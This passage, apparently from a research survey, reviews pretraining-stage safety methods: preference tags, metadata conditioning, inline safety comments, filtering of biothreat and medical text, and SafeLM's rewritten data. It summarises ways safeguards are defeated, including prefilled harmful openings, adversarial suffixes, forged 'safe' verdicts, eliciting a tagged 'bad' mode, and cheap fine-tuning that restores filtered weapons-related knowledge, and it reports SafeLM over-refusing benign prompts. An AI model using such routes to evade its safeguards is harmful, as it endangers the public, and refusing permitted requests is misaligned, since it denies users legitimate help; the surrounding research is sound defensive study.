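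The formula makes the weak result for reward weighting less surprising. For toxicity, β was 1 and R lies between −1 and 0, so the weight lies between 0.37 and 1. Even the most toxic sentence therefore kept more than a third of its influence, and nothing in the text marked it as toxic.

The average toxicity of the samples was 0.0141 with ordinary pretraining and 0.0011, about a thirteenth as much, with conditional training. The toxicity scores for conditional training and filtering were still falling at the end of the run. However, the same classifier tagged the training data and scored the samples. Part of the improvement could come from the model learning to avoid whatever that classifier reacts to, and offensive text that the classifier misses would count as clean in both the training data and the samples.

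The team then tested the models with automated red-teaming, in which one model searches for prompts that make another misbehave. In each of ten rounds, the team gave InstructGPT four earlier prompts, favoring successful ones, and it generated 20 new ones. Even after the tenth round, the conditionally trained models' responses scored up to ten times better than ordinary models' responses on toxicity and personal information. Unlikelihood training was by far the most robust on toxicity but the least robust on personal information, so it is hard to recommend.

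The conditionally trained model still has some weaknesses that averages over many prompts don't show. In the team's examples of the most successful attacks, the best prompt against the ordinary model produced responses with an average toxicity of 0.96, compared with 0.16 for the conditionally trained one. But the conditionally trained model did worse on personal information, where a prompt listing made-up email addresses scored 0.058 against it, while the best prompt against the ordinary model scored 0.036. Scores for every method were still rising after ten rounds, so a more persistent attacker would probably have done better.

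Conditional training, which adds the tags, lowered capability little or not at all on most tests. After fine-tuning on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, the model trained with toxicity tags averaged 71.4, against 72.1 for the ordinary model and 71.0 for the filtered one. The model trained with personal-information tags averaged 72.5, against 72.1 for the ordinary model. These differences are about the size of the variation between repeated runs. But conditional training did worse than ordinary pretraining on HumanEval, which tests whether the code a model writes works. Only filtering matched ordinary pretraining there, and it did so on the measure that allows 100 attempts per problem.

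### Tagging from the start or fine-tuning afterwards

The study's boldest claim is that using preferences throughout pretraining works better than adding them at the end. To test it, Korbak and colleagues took ordinary models that had completed 50 or 90 per cent of pretraining and trained them on the remaining data with each of the five objectives. Every model was trained on the same total amount of text.

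None of the fine-tuned models matched conditional training from the beginning on any task. On personal information, conditional training from the beginning reached a misalignment score of 0.0013, compared with 0.0018 for fine-tuning on the second half of the data and 0.0023 for fine-tuning on the last tenth. Attackers needed ten rounds of red-teaming to bring the model pretrained with tags to the score that a fine-tuned model had after one round.

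Even the shorter fine-tuning run used 10 per cent of the training budget, much more than the 2 per cent or less in the published examples the team cites. This larger share favoured fine-tuning in the comparison. But fine-tuning was also at a disadvantage, because a model that first sees the two tags at that stage has to learn what they mean. The team saw a noticeable drop in both alignment and capability over the first 100 million tokens, almost a third of the shorter run. This disadvantage can't explain the whole gap, because fine-tuning methods that need no new tags also did worse than conditional pretraining.

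The comparison also leaves out the kind of reinforcement learning used in RLHF, because the team's results with it were not competitive with supervised fine-tuning. The model trained on tagged text from the beginning had feedback on every sentence in 3.32 billion tokens, while the fine-tuned models had feedback on half or a tenth of that. The experiment therefore shows that more feedback, starting earlier, gives a better result, but it doesn't separate the effect of starting early from that of having more feedback.

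In a summary for the Alignment Forum, also called *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, members of the team suggest that a model learns good behaviour more easily than it forgets bad behaviour. They call this explanation the "fresh start hypothesis" and say they have no strong evidence for it. They also expect tagging to reduce the number of RLHF examples needed to turn a model into a useful assistant.

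### Larger models and richer tags

The models in the 2023 study had 124 million parameters, which was tiny even for the time. Olmo 3's larger version has about 260 times as many, and one of its midtraining runs used 30 times as many tokens as were used to pretrain the study's models. Whether the results carry over to larger models matters because nobody would deploy one this small as an assistant.

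Google appears to have been the first to try something similar at a much larger scale. Korbak and colleagues mention follow-up work on PaLM 2, Google's main language model of 2023, that got good results on toxicity by adding control tokens to only a fraction of the pretraining data. Rallio (2023), in *Conditional Pretraining of Large Language Models*, a note for the open-data organisation LAION, also lists PaLM 2 as a model that used the method.

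Rallio's own models have 3, 7 and 20 billion parameters, but they are released base models trained further on tagged text, with up to about 2 million examples of 2,048 tokens each. Their tags describe the content in ordinary words. Rallio illustrates the tags' effect with a toy chatbot that is helpful or very unhelpful depending on the tags. This example suggests that tags can control behaviour in larger models, but it doesn't measure how reliably they do so.

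Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) report the best measurements at an intermediate scale in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*. They put the web address of each document's source in front of its text and trained models of 600 million to 8 billion parameters from scratch, most of them on 160 billion tokens. They were mainly interested in efficiency, and found that a 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way matched the average benchmark score of an ordinary one trained on 50 per cent more data.

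The addresses also worked as a safety control. When the team started the text with Wikipedia's address, average toxicity fell to a fraction of its usual level, as measured by the same classifier Korbak and colleagues used. Nobody had to score the training documents, because the model had learned what Wikipedia articles are like, and they contain few insults. The same address also reduced toxicity in an ordinary model, presumably because ordinary web text contains addresses too, but the reduction was smaller.

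Developers of production models have since used tags, though for other purposes. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a model with 11 billion active parameters whose developers put labels for content type, language, domain and source before every training example. After about 3.8 trillion tokens, they stopped training the model to predict these labels and kept them only as context. Tagging trillions of tokens is evidently practical, but these labels don't indicate whether the text is acceptable.

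A preference tag with only two values, "good" and "bad", may be too coarse to bring the same gain in efficiency. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that fine-grained labels speed up pretraining, while coarse ones make no noticeable difference. If so, a developer would have to justify the compute used to score the data by the improvement in safety alone. Korbak and colleagues argue that scoring takes little compute, since the classifier can be much smaller than the model in training.

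Another drawback of two fixed tags is that the developer must decide what they mean before pretraining begins. Castillo and colleagues replace them with a vocabulary of 844 features. They start with the 65,536 features of a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down an existing language model's internal activity into parts that people can often interpret. They remove unclear features and group similar ones, then label each segment of the pretraining text with features it has and features it lacks. A separate part of their network processes these labels. The part that generates text can use the labels but can't alter them, so a prompt can't directly change them.

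They trained versions with 3 billion and 400 million parameters. According to their results, the larger one follows its settings more strongly than comparable open models follow prompts or direct edits to their internal activity, and it withstands adversarial prompts that defeat those methods. The smaller one also did better than a conventional model of the same size trained with the same recipe. These results support the idea of building control into pretraining. They are weaker evidence about simple preference tags, because the features, the separate channel and the changes to the training data all differ from the 2023 method.

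### Safety comments after the text

A tag before a sentence guides what the model writes. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) instead put the judgement after the text, as a comment on what the model has just read or written. They call this Safety Reflection Pretraining.

Each pretraining document is split into segments of at most about 100 words, keeping sentences whole where possible. A small classifier with 600 million parameters labels each segment "safe" or "unsafe", giving a category such as violence if it is unsafe, and a program adds the label to the text as a comment. After an "unsafe" label, the program also inserts the end-of-text marker so that the model learns to stop there. The responses used for supervised fine-tuning get the same kind of comments, plus a label for the user's request at the start. The finished assistant produces these comments as it writes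 and can stop when it has started to say something harmful.

The case for marking text rather than just cleaning the data comes from an artificial world of drugs and health outcomes that the team built. In this world it is harmless to say that a drug causes heart failure, since patients need to know about side effects, but harmful to name a drug when asked for something that causes heart failure. The team removed all text of the harmful kind and trained a model with 135 million parameters on the rest. The model learned from the harmless text which outcomes each drug causes, and could still name a drug when asked for a harmful outcome. When the attacker wrote the opening of the answer, the model gave harmful answers 30.6 per cent of the time. Removing every mention of bad outcomes brought this close to zero, but accuracy on legitimate questions fell from 73.5 to 53.9 per cent. Safety comments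 reduced harmful answers to 7.6 per cent, with an accuracy of 75.0 per cent.

To test the method on realistic text, Li and colleagues pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages, then fine-tuned them on conversations that included safety examples. They compared the model trained with safety comments to one trained the same way without them, and to SafeLM, a model of the same size whose developers filtered and rewrote its pretraining data and added harmfulness tags. All three refused nearly every direct harmful request, so differences appeared only under attack.

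The team used two attacks on the input. In one, the attacker supplies the first 20 characters of a harmful answer and lets the model continue. In the other, a search procedure finds a string of characters that makes the model more likely to comply when added to the request. The model trained with safety comments was the most robust in every test. The table shows how often models complied with harmful requests, depending on which stages of training included the comments. DirectHarm4 and AdvBench are collections of such requests.

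| Training stages with safety comments | Harmful opening supplied | Added string, DirectHarm4 | Added string, AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.2% | 21.2% | 35.7% |
| Pretraining only | 65.5% | 22.4% | 60.2% |
| Post-training only | 17.7% | 4.9% | 7.4% |
| Both | 7.5% | 2.9% | 1.6% |

Most of the improvement comes from post-training. Adding comments at that stage alone cuts compliance with a supplied opening from 64.2 to 17.7 per cent. Adding them to pretraining as well cuts it to 7.5 per cent, removing more than half of the remaining failures. The team attributes this further drop partly to better judgement. With comments in both stages, the model recognised 91.2 per cent of unsafe responses, against 80.4 per cent with comments in post-training alone, though it also raised slightly more false alarms.

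General ability hardly changed. The model trained with comments averaged 46.8 on six knowledge and language tests, compared with 47.6 for the model without them. The ranking of the methods was the same in models from 135 million to 4 billion parameters. However, the models that saw comments only in post-training improved quickly at judging safety as size increased, so the advantage of adding comments during pretraining might be smaller in a much larger model. Li and colleagues suggest that adding comments to a later part of the pretraining data may be enough.

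### Noisy scores, a "bad" mode and forgotten tags

Both methods depend on a classifier that reads the entire pretraining set, and harmful documents are usually rarer than in the example with 1,000 documents. If only 10 of the 1,000 were toxic, the same classifier would flag 9 of them along with about 50 harmless ones, so most of the "bad" set would be harmless. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) deliberately chose a threshold that would miss few severe documents. It then checked 975 documents that its classifier had put in the severe category and confirmed only 2.7 per cent as severe, while 61 per cent were benign. Typical false alarms were safety data sheets, source code and records of who owns a web address.

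Conditional training can tolerate many false alarms, as its founding study shows. The team said in a reply on the forum post that they usually set strict thresholds, tagging only about the safest 5 per cent of sentences "good". The rest were tagged "bad", though most were presumably harmless. A filter that strict would leave very little to train on. False alarms do more damage in Safety Reflection Pretraining, because each one adds an end marker in the middle of a harmless document and teaches the model to stop there.

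The team's reply also confirmed that the models tend to produce toxic text when they start from the "bad" tag. The method changes the model's propensity to produce such text but leaves the capability in place, and the tag makes it easy to elicit. One reader proposed deleting the "bad" tag from the vocabulary before release, so that anyone who wanted the bad mode would have to rediscover it. That would stop a casual user, but someone with the weights could train a new tag or fine-tune the model on toxic text. The problem is worse when the tags are ordinary words. Gao and colleagues found that invented web addresses steer models as well as real ones, and any user can type an address into a prompt.

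Safety comments can be exploited in a similar way. In the artificial drug world, Li and colleagues started the model's answer with a "safe" verdict, as though it had already approved the request. In a harder version of that world, where the model had to combine two facts, the forged verdict raised the rate of harmful answers from 0.4 to 16.8 per cent for a model pretrained with safety comments. A model pretrained without them gave harmful answers 64.2 per cent of the time after the same forged verdict.

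Later training can also undo what the model learned from the tags. The clearest example is the "pretraining only" row in the table. Before fine-tuning, the comments had reduced harmful completions from 9.9 to 2.9 per cent on a test for base models. After fine-tuning on conversations without comments, the model was no safer than one pretrained without them. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the Wikipedia address still reduced toxicity after they trained on the last 10 per cent of their data without addresses. But removing addresses from the same kind of web text is a much milder change than turning a base model into an assistant.

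They needed that final stretch because a model can come to depend on its tags. When they trained a model only on text with addresses and then tested it without addresses, its score on a set of hard science questions fell from 42.7 to 28.8. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found a similar weakness with artificial grammars. Models trained with tags became worse at inferring a text's hidden properties from a short passage.

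The hardest test for safety comments is deliberate fine-tuning. Li and colleagues report that their model resists it as long as the developer controls the process, mixes about 30 of the original safety examples into the customer's data and adds a marker that prompts the first comment. Without these two measures, compliance with harmful requests rose from 0 to 20.8 per cent after fine-tuning on harmless mathematics problems, and from 7.0 to 79.5 per cent after fine-tuning on harmful examples. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can leave out both measures, so safety comments offer little protection against tampering with such models.

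### A method on both sides of the division

Like MetaAlign, conditional pretraining belongs to both the training-time and inference-time categories, because the model learns the tags in training and someone chooses one at generation. Gao and colleagues' benchmark results show that the training matters. Adding a suitable web address to each task raised the average score of a model trained with addresses by 0.5 points, compared with 0.1 for an ordinary model. But without a tag in the prompt, a conditionally trained model has to infer from the context which kind of text to produce, and it may still produce the "bad" kind.

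A company can add MetaAlign to a finished model by fine-tuning, but if the 2023 results are right, preference tags have to be in the training text from an early stage.

Safety Reflection Pretraining is even harder to classify as either training-time or inference-time. The model writes the safety comments itself, so nobody supplies a tag, and the comments act as a check on its output while it is in use. But the model learns to write them in pretraining and loses the benefit unless post-training continues the practice. Li and colleagues' table shows that removing the comments from either training stage makes the result worse. Anyone allowing only one label per method would have to choose between pretraining, post-training and inference.

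## Removing harmful text before pretraining

Data filtering deletes harmful passages before a model can learn from them. A model trained on tagged or commented text still learns what those passages contain. Chen, Tucker and colleagues count this as a weakness of conditional training in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025). Korbak and colleagues included filtering among their five objectives, with offensive language as one target. More recent experiments mostly try to keep a model from learning science that could help someone make a weapon.

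### Building a filter

A developer first has to define what to remove. In *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), researchers from the non-profit EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute wanted a model that knew little about biological threats. Working with dangerous material would have been risky, so they used a proxy, WMDP-Bio. It is a public set of multiple-choice questions on harmless topics closely related to dangerous ones, and it comes with 24,453 related documents.

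A language model extracted key terms from those documents to make a blocklist, and a program searched the training data for the terms. Documents with fewer than two of them, about 92 per cent of all pretraining documents, stayed in without further checks.

A document that contains the word "pathogen" may just be a leaflet about washing hands, so the pipeline has a second step. A classifier estimates the probability that each flagged document belongs to the target category, and the pipeline removes those that score above a chosen threshold. The classifier is a small language model that the team fine-tuned on 198,184 labelled documents. The whole filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 processors, and the classifier used less than 1 per cent as much computation as training the main language model.

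Deleting documents also leaves less text to train on, which could weaken the model regardless of what the documents were about. O'Brien and colleagues made up the difference by repeating a little of the remaining data, so that every model trained on 550 billion tokens. Chen and colleagues drew their filtered set from a larger pool until it had as many examples as the unfiltered one. Both teams then trained new models from scratch.

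O'Brien and colleagues tested two filters on models with 6.9 billion parameters. The "strong" filter removed everything the blocklist flagged, without using the classifier. This removed 8.42 per cent of the pretraining documents and 9.36 per cent of the midtraining documents. The "weak" filter treated the pretraining data the same way but used the classifier on the midtraining data, where it removed 4.96 per cent. The study is therefore mainly a test of keyword search, since neither filter used the classifier on the pretraining data.

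### Missed harmful text and lost useful text

Every filter misses some harmful documents and removes some harmless ones. Recall is the share of harmful documents that it removes, and precision is the share of removed documents that are harmful. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports 98 per cent recall and 44 per cent precision for O'Brien and colleagues' biology classifier. At those rates, a filter removes 98 of every 100 harmful documents, along with about 125 harmless ones. A higher threshold for removal would keep some of those harmless documents but let more harmful ones through.

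Some documents are both harmful and useful, so even a perfect classifier would have a cost. Young (2026), in *If It's Nice, Do It Twice*, offers a formula for it. Let U be the set of useful documents, B the useful documents that are also harmful, and S the share of harmful documents that the filter removes. Then

share of useful documents lost ≤ S · |B| / |U|

If 20,000 of a million useful documents are also harmful and the filter removes 90 per cent of harmful text, it removes at most 1.8 per cent of the useful documents. Young presents this as a general bound, but it holds only if the filter never removes harmless text and does not remove dual-use documents at a higher rate than other harmful ones. At 44 per cent precision, the filter removes more harmless text than harmful text, so the actual loss could be much larger.

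Filtering errors may also affect some groups more than others. Early work on toxicity filtering found that filters can remove text by or about minorities, and O'Brien and colleagues cite several 2021 studies of such cultural biases. For example, a blocklist that treats a word for a sexual orientation as a sign of pornography will also delete health advice and personal essays that use the word.

Text that a filter misses matters because a model may need very little of it to learn what the filter was meant to remove. Shilov and colleagues trained models with 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, treating Spanish as the knowledge to remove, and deliberately left some of the Spanish unlabelled. The filtered models became noticeably better at Spanish when even a few Spanish stories slipped through.

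One proposed alternative to filtering tolerates a classifier's failure to catch some harmful text. It reserves a small group of weights for the unwanted subject and allows text labelled as harmful to change only those weights. Harmful text that the classifier missed also tends to change mostly the reserved weights, so when the developer sets them to zero after training, much of what the model learned from that text disappears too. In a test with biology articles on Wikipedia, this method removed more biology than filtering did for the same loss of other knowledge, but it slowed general learning by about 6 per cent.

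Young suggests filtering repeatedly, with each new model cleaning the data for the next. If every round catches 80 per cent of the remaining harmful text, 4 per cent is left after two rounds. Nobody has tested this, and Young acknowledges that the text one round misses is probably harder for the next to catch.

### How much the filtered models know

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, compared six ways of finding text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The one that needed the least compute matched a list of names, and another used a simple statistical classifier based on pairs of words. Two more measured whether a model specialised in CBRN text predicted a document much better than an ordinary model did. The last two used a language model to judge documents against written rules, one by prompting it and the other by fine-tuning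 it on labelled examples.

The team had no labelled documents to test the classifiers on, so it had Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer harmless science questions and harmful CBRN questions, and used the answers as test documents. Claude with a prompt did best, with an F1 score of 0.96, compared with 0.94 for a much smaller fine-tuned model. F1 combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. Running Claude on all the pretraining data would have been too expensive, so the team scanned the data with the small model and tried using Claude to check what it flagged. Models pretrained after this double check answered harmful questions slightly more accurately than those pretrained without any filter. Chen and colleagues suspect this is because real documents differ too much from the artificial ones. A high score on artificial documents is therefore weak evidence that a classifier will work well as a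 filter.

They chose the small classifier alone. With it, accuracy on the harmful questions dropped from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent, with a margin of 0.4 points on each figure. The questions have four options, so guessing scores 25 per cent, and the team measured the reduction relative to that:

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 ≈ 33%

The headline figure of 33 per cent thus corresponds to 2.9 percentage points. If both accuracies were off by 0.4 points in opposite directions, the figure could be anywhere from 25 to 41 per cent. The unfiltered model also had little of this knowledge, so the experiment is weaker evidence about models that do well on such questions. Filtering caused no significant drop in general knowledge, chemistry and biology, prose or code. Mathematics scores rose at some thresholds and fell at others, but did not drop significantly at the chosen one.

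Always choosing the longest answer gets 46 per cent of the WMDP-Bio questions right, so O'Brien and colleagues removed every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also made a set of 1,076 questions in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models scored at about chance on this set. On the ordinary multiple-choice questions they did worse than the unfiltered model, as intended, but circuit breaking reduced scores further. Circuit breaking is a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes harmful material. Neither filter noticeably affected scores on tests of other knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension.

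### Putting the knowledge back

The strongest argument for filtering is that it resists tampering. O'Brien and colleagues attacked their models by fine-tuning them on the WMDP-Bio documents for 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted throughout, withstanding more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with post-training safeguards. The team also fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia text, as a well-meaning customer might. Circuit breaking, a post-training safeguard, quickly stopped working, but the filtered models showed no increase in biothreat knowledge.

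An attacker can get around filtering without changing any weights by putting the missing information in the prompt. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the relevant abstracts. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and a supplied abstract. A filtered model's ability to use supplied text can even be useful to a company that keeps its weights private, because the company could give only trusted users access to a database of dual-use research through the model.

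Other experiments show how much the measured resistance depends on the test. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) removed medical documents as a harmless stand-in for dangerous ones. It tested how much medical text the filtered model needed in fine-tuning to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. The table compares the paper's largest model with the other two studies. RMU is an unlearning method that replaces the model's internal representation of a subject with noise.

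| Study | Model size | Subject removed | Fine-tuning that filtering withstood | Post-training method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Biothreat proxies | Up to 305 million tokens | Circuit breaking: less than a tenth as much |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Biology | 85 to 92 million tokens | RMU: 13 million tokens |
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1 billion | Medicine | 0.10 million tokens | RMU added to filtering: 0.15 million tokens |

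The first and last rows differ by a factor of about 3,000, probably in part because O'Brien and colleagues tested whether the model could answer questions, while Glarou and Jaggi tested how well it predicted the kind of text the attacker used, which is easier to improve. Glarou and Jaggi also chose the learning rate that undid each safeguard fastest. All of these numbers depend on the attack and the test as well as on the filtering.

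Even 305 million tokens is not much for a determined attacker. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one of O'Brien and colleagues' attacks takes about ten hours on a single processor and costs about $50. O'Brien and colleagues expect getting good data to be a bigger obstacle than computing power, and note that the WMDP questions and documents cost over $200,000 to make. This obstacle is smaller if the removed data is easy to find. Maiwald and colleagues removed viral proteins from the training data of models that learn from protein sequences instead of words, then fine-tuned the models on the sequences they had left out. Restoring even the largest model's performance on viral proteins cost no more than about $80.

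### Removing tokens instead of documents

Removing a whole document because two of its sentences are harmful also discards the harmless text, while keeping the document leaves the harmful sentences in the training data. A model can learn from such small fragments when there are enough of them. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some basic French from the few French phrases in its English training pages. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, mention this as one reason to filter individual tokens. In their experiments, they trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, using medicine as the subject to remove and biology as the neighbouring subject to keep.

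Their classifier decides whether each token belongs to a medical passage, taking into account the words on both sides. They tested two ways of dealing with the medical tokens. Loss masking leaves them in the text but doesn't train the model to predict them. This amounts to adding a weight w to each position in the ordinary loss:

loss = −(1/T) · Σₜ wₜ · log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where w is 0 for a medical token and 1 for any other. The model can still use medical words as context for the words that follow. Removal also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never sees it, though the surrounding sentence may stop making sense.

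They used a sparse autoencoder to label tokens for training the classifier. They picked out about 600 features with medical descriptions, such as references to health information, and labelled a token as medical if at least two of them were unusually active. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens to capture whole phrases like "insert the catheter". Labelling all the data this way would have taken too much compute, so they labelled a sample and used it to train a much smaller classifier.

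When both methods reduced medical knowledge by the same amount, token filtering preserved more biology knowledge than document filtering. Rathi and Radford also calculated how much computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as their filtered 1.8-billion-parameter models. It would need a thirtieth of the filtered model's training computation to match document filtering, and less than a seven-thousandth to match token removal. These fractions exaggerate the practical difference, because prediction improves slowly as computation increases. On two medical exams, models trained with either kind of filtering scored close to chance.

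Glarou and Jaggi tested token removal independently. In their 1-billion-parameter models, undoing token removal took 2.16 times as much fine-tuning as undoing document filtering. But when both methods removed 20 per cent of tokens, the token-filtered model lost more knowledge of biology and was slightly worse at predicting general text. It might have done better with a less aggressive filter.

Token filtering also made it easier to teach the model to refuse. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their chat models to decline health questions and answer everything else. The model trained with token removal declined new health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no noticeable increase in refusals elsewhere. The model trained with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions. Rathi and Radford suggest that a model can easily tell tokens it has trained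 on from ones it hasn't, so it learns to refuse the unfamiliar ones. If so, the method is too crude to teach different behaviour for different medical fields. The models trained on filtered data were worse than unfiltered ones at telling neurology from infectious disease.

### Larger models and use by developers

Filtering appears to remove a larger share of the unwanted ability as models grow. Rathi and Radford saw this in models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Maiwald and colleagues found the same in protein models from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, which they tested on predicting the effects of mutations. As the models grew, those trained without viral proteins improved only 36 per cent as much as unfiltered models on viral proteins, but 99 per cent as much on other proteins.

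It is less clear whether tamper resistance also grows with model size. In the protein models, the lost ability was harder to restore as size increased. But Glarou and Jaggi's largest model needed slightly less fine-tuning to undo document filtering than their smallest, which had 113 million parameters. Rathi and Radford warn that very capable models might learn a dangerous subject from the few examples that a filter misses, or from search results. The largest filtered model in these studies with a published size has 6.9 billion parameters, so these questions remain open for leading commercial systems.

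Developers filter their pretraining data but publish few details. O'Brien and colleagues list several companies that mention removing harmful content, but note that none says precisely what it removed, how much, or how it checked the result. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) is more specific about categories. Beam's developers removed sexual content and sensitive personal data from all their pretraining text, but they describe detection tailored to individual harms as future work. This filtering is much more general than the filtering in the experiments on weapons knowledge. Developers of biological models have been more targeted. According to Maiwald and colleagues, the developers of Evo 2 and ESM3-open both left out viral data to reduce the risk of misuse.

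A practical drawback of filtering is that it withholds the removed knowledge from every user, including vaccine researchers. A company that wanted to offer different levels of access would have to train a separate model for each. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) tests an alternative that isolates several kinds of dual-use knowledge within one model. In the experiment, a single model with 800 million parameters matched the results of filtering, which needed five times as many parameters in total because each level of access had its own model.

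### Whether filtering counts as alignment

Filtering arguably isn't an alignment method. It doesn't involve comparing responses or rewarding good ones, and the model still learns by next-token prediction. Filtering limits capability by keeping the model ignorant, but as Glarou and Jaggi observe, it provides no explicit signal about how the model should behave on the removed topic. A model trained without virology texts may comply with an attacker's requests just as readily but give worse answers.

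O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in only a small number of documents, but not for propensities such as toxicity or willingness to comply with harmful requests. They also tested models that another team had trained on data filtered for harmful content in general, and these did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than models trained on unfiltered data. Rathi and Radford call their aim "capability shaping" and treat filtering for alignment as a related but separate direction.

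Surveys include other methods that use neither a reward nor preference data, so lacking both can't disqualify filtering. Supervised fine-tuning uses next-token prediction on chosen responses, and a system prompt involves no training objective. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, a paper about how governments and companies could misuse alignment methods for censorship, list pretraining filtering among the most common of these methods, along with preference optimisation, system prompts and safety classifiers. Yet they also call the text that developers filter a "pre-alignment corpus", as if alignment had not started.

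The distinction between changing the data and changing the objective is also less sharp than it looks. In the weighted loss above, ordinary training gives every token a weight of 1, and filtering gives the unwanted ones a weight of 0. Glarou and Jaggi's own method in effect gives them a negative weight, because after every 50 ordinary training steps it takes one step that makes the removed medical text less probable. With this method, restoring medical knowledge in their largest model took 20 times as much fine-tuning as with filtering alone. The method clearly changes the objective, but it serves the same purpose as filtering, so it would be odd to count only one of them as alignment.

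Filters can also use rewards and preferences. Korbak and colleagues used the same reward scores for filtering as for tagging. Young proposes using a model to pick the better document to learn from in each pair, then sampling the preferred documents more often. This resembles preference optimisation, but applies it to training documents instead of responses.

The objection that filtering only limits capability is harder to answer, and someone who defines alignment in terms of a model's propensities can reasonably leave filtering out. The same definition would exclude unlearning, which *Inference-Time Control for Trustworthy Large Language Models* includes among its inference-time methods. It would also exclude the input checks in Pan and colleagues' survey of training-free alignment, since these stop a request without changing what the model tends to do. It would still cover some filtering,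 because Chen and colleagues suggest removing documents that encourage deception or sabotage by AI systems, partly in the hope of making models less inclined to do either.

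## Adding and rewriting text to teach aligned behaviour

Filtering only removes text, so it can't show a model how to respond when someone asks about the missing subject. Developers can add text that does, usually written or rewritten by another language model. This synthetic pretraining data can present the facts from an unsafe page in a safer context, give examples of refusal and moral reasoning, or describe how AI systems behave, in the hope that a model trained on the descriptions will behave the same way.

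### Rewritten pages, refusals and moral lessons

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) used four steps to train SafeLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model: filtering, rewriting harmful pages, adding refusals with moral reasoning, and tagging. Li and colleagues later compared SafeLM with their own model.

The team first scored web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (very harmful). A 7-billion-parameter language model and a smaller classifier each scored every page, and the team used the higher score to miss as few unsafe pages as possible. Automatic scoring can go badly wrong. For example, one model the team tried gave a 4 to an article about a student's robotic sunglasses, citing self-harm and radiation exposure.

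A language model rewrote pages with scores from 1 to 3 in 12 formats, including podcasts and classroom lectures, producing more than 100 billion tokens. In one example, the original page shows a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, with a caption and an empty comment section. The new version is a conversation in which a parent tells a child what lynchings were and how they relate to racism. The rewriting is supposed to preserve the facts while explaining why they are sensitive, but the excerpt Maini and colleagues print doesn't mention Duluth or 1920, so some facts are probably lost.

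For pages with scores of 4 or 5, the team generated dialogues instead. One speaker asks for something harmful, and the other politely declines, explains the problem and sometimes suggests an alternative. The team replaced the labels "User" and "Assistant" with various names and occupations, so that the refusals don't all look like chatbot transcripts. A model then turned the dialogues into articles that teach a moral lesson and resemble ordinary educational web pages.

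The team inserted the tag, a special token, at random positions in unsafe passages, in an amount equal to 5 per cent of their length. It never appears in safe text, so the model learns to predict it where the content is harmful. A matching decoding method extends several candidate continuations at once and discards the half in which the tag is most probable as the next token. The training run covered 600 billion tokens, according to the settings on the released model's page, locuslab's *SafeLM-1.7B Instruct*.

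Maini and colleagues first tested their models straight after pretraining, when harmful prompts succeeded 44 per cent of the time with the ordinary base model and 11 per cent with the safety-pretrained one. The team then fine-tuned all versions on conversations that included safety examples, and they all looked similarly safe. Finally, it fine-tuned them on school mathematics problems, unrelated to safety, and tested them again. The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded in this last test. Each row from the third onwards adds something to the row above.

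| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unchanged web data | 38.8% |
| Only pages with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Plus rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| Plus refusals | 25.1% |
| Plus moral education | 20.0% |
| Plus tags | 8.4% |

Maini and colleagues write that moral education brings the largest gain, but in their results it lowered the rate by 5.1 points, less than rewritten pages (10.2), refusals (8.5) or tags (11.6). The comparison is a little unfair to moral education, because it came after the other additions had already removed many failures, and because its articles repeat the content of the refusal dialogues.

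Training only on the safest pages made the model slightly worse than training on the unaltered web data. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model that has never seen unsafe text doesn't learn how to respond to it. A difference of five points between two training runs is weak evidence for this. The timing of the tags seems to matter more. When the team added them only in fine-tuning, harmful requests succeeded about 30 per cent of the time after the mathematics training, almost four times as often as when the tags were added in pretraining.

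Training with rewritten pages, refusals and moral education hardly changed general ability. The average over nine benchmarks went from 42.8 to 42.9 per cent, although the score on a trivia test fell from 35.2 to 33.3. The team also found no increase in refusals on 300 harmless requests that sounded harmful. However, a later paper, *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, reports that SafeLM refused 33.2 per cent of benign prompts, about twice as many as that paper's own models. Fine-tuning SafeLM's base model on different conversations reduced this to 17.3 per cent but made attacks succeed more often. Some of the finished model's robustness therefore comes from refusing too much, and its post-training is at least partly responsible for those excess refusals.

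### Descriptions of AI systems

Web text includes many descriptions of AI, from stories about HAL 9000 to research papers on deceptive models. If most of them show AI systems behaving badly, a model trained on them might also behave badly when it acts as an AI assistant. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) calls this self-fulfilling misalignment, a term from a 2025 essay by the researcher Alex Turner, and tests it by changing the text about AI in a model's pretraining data.

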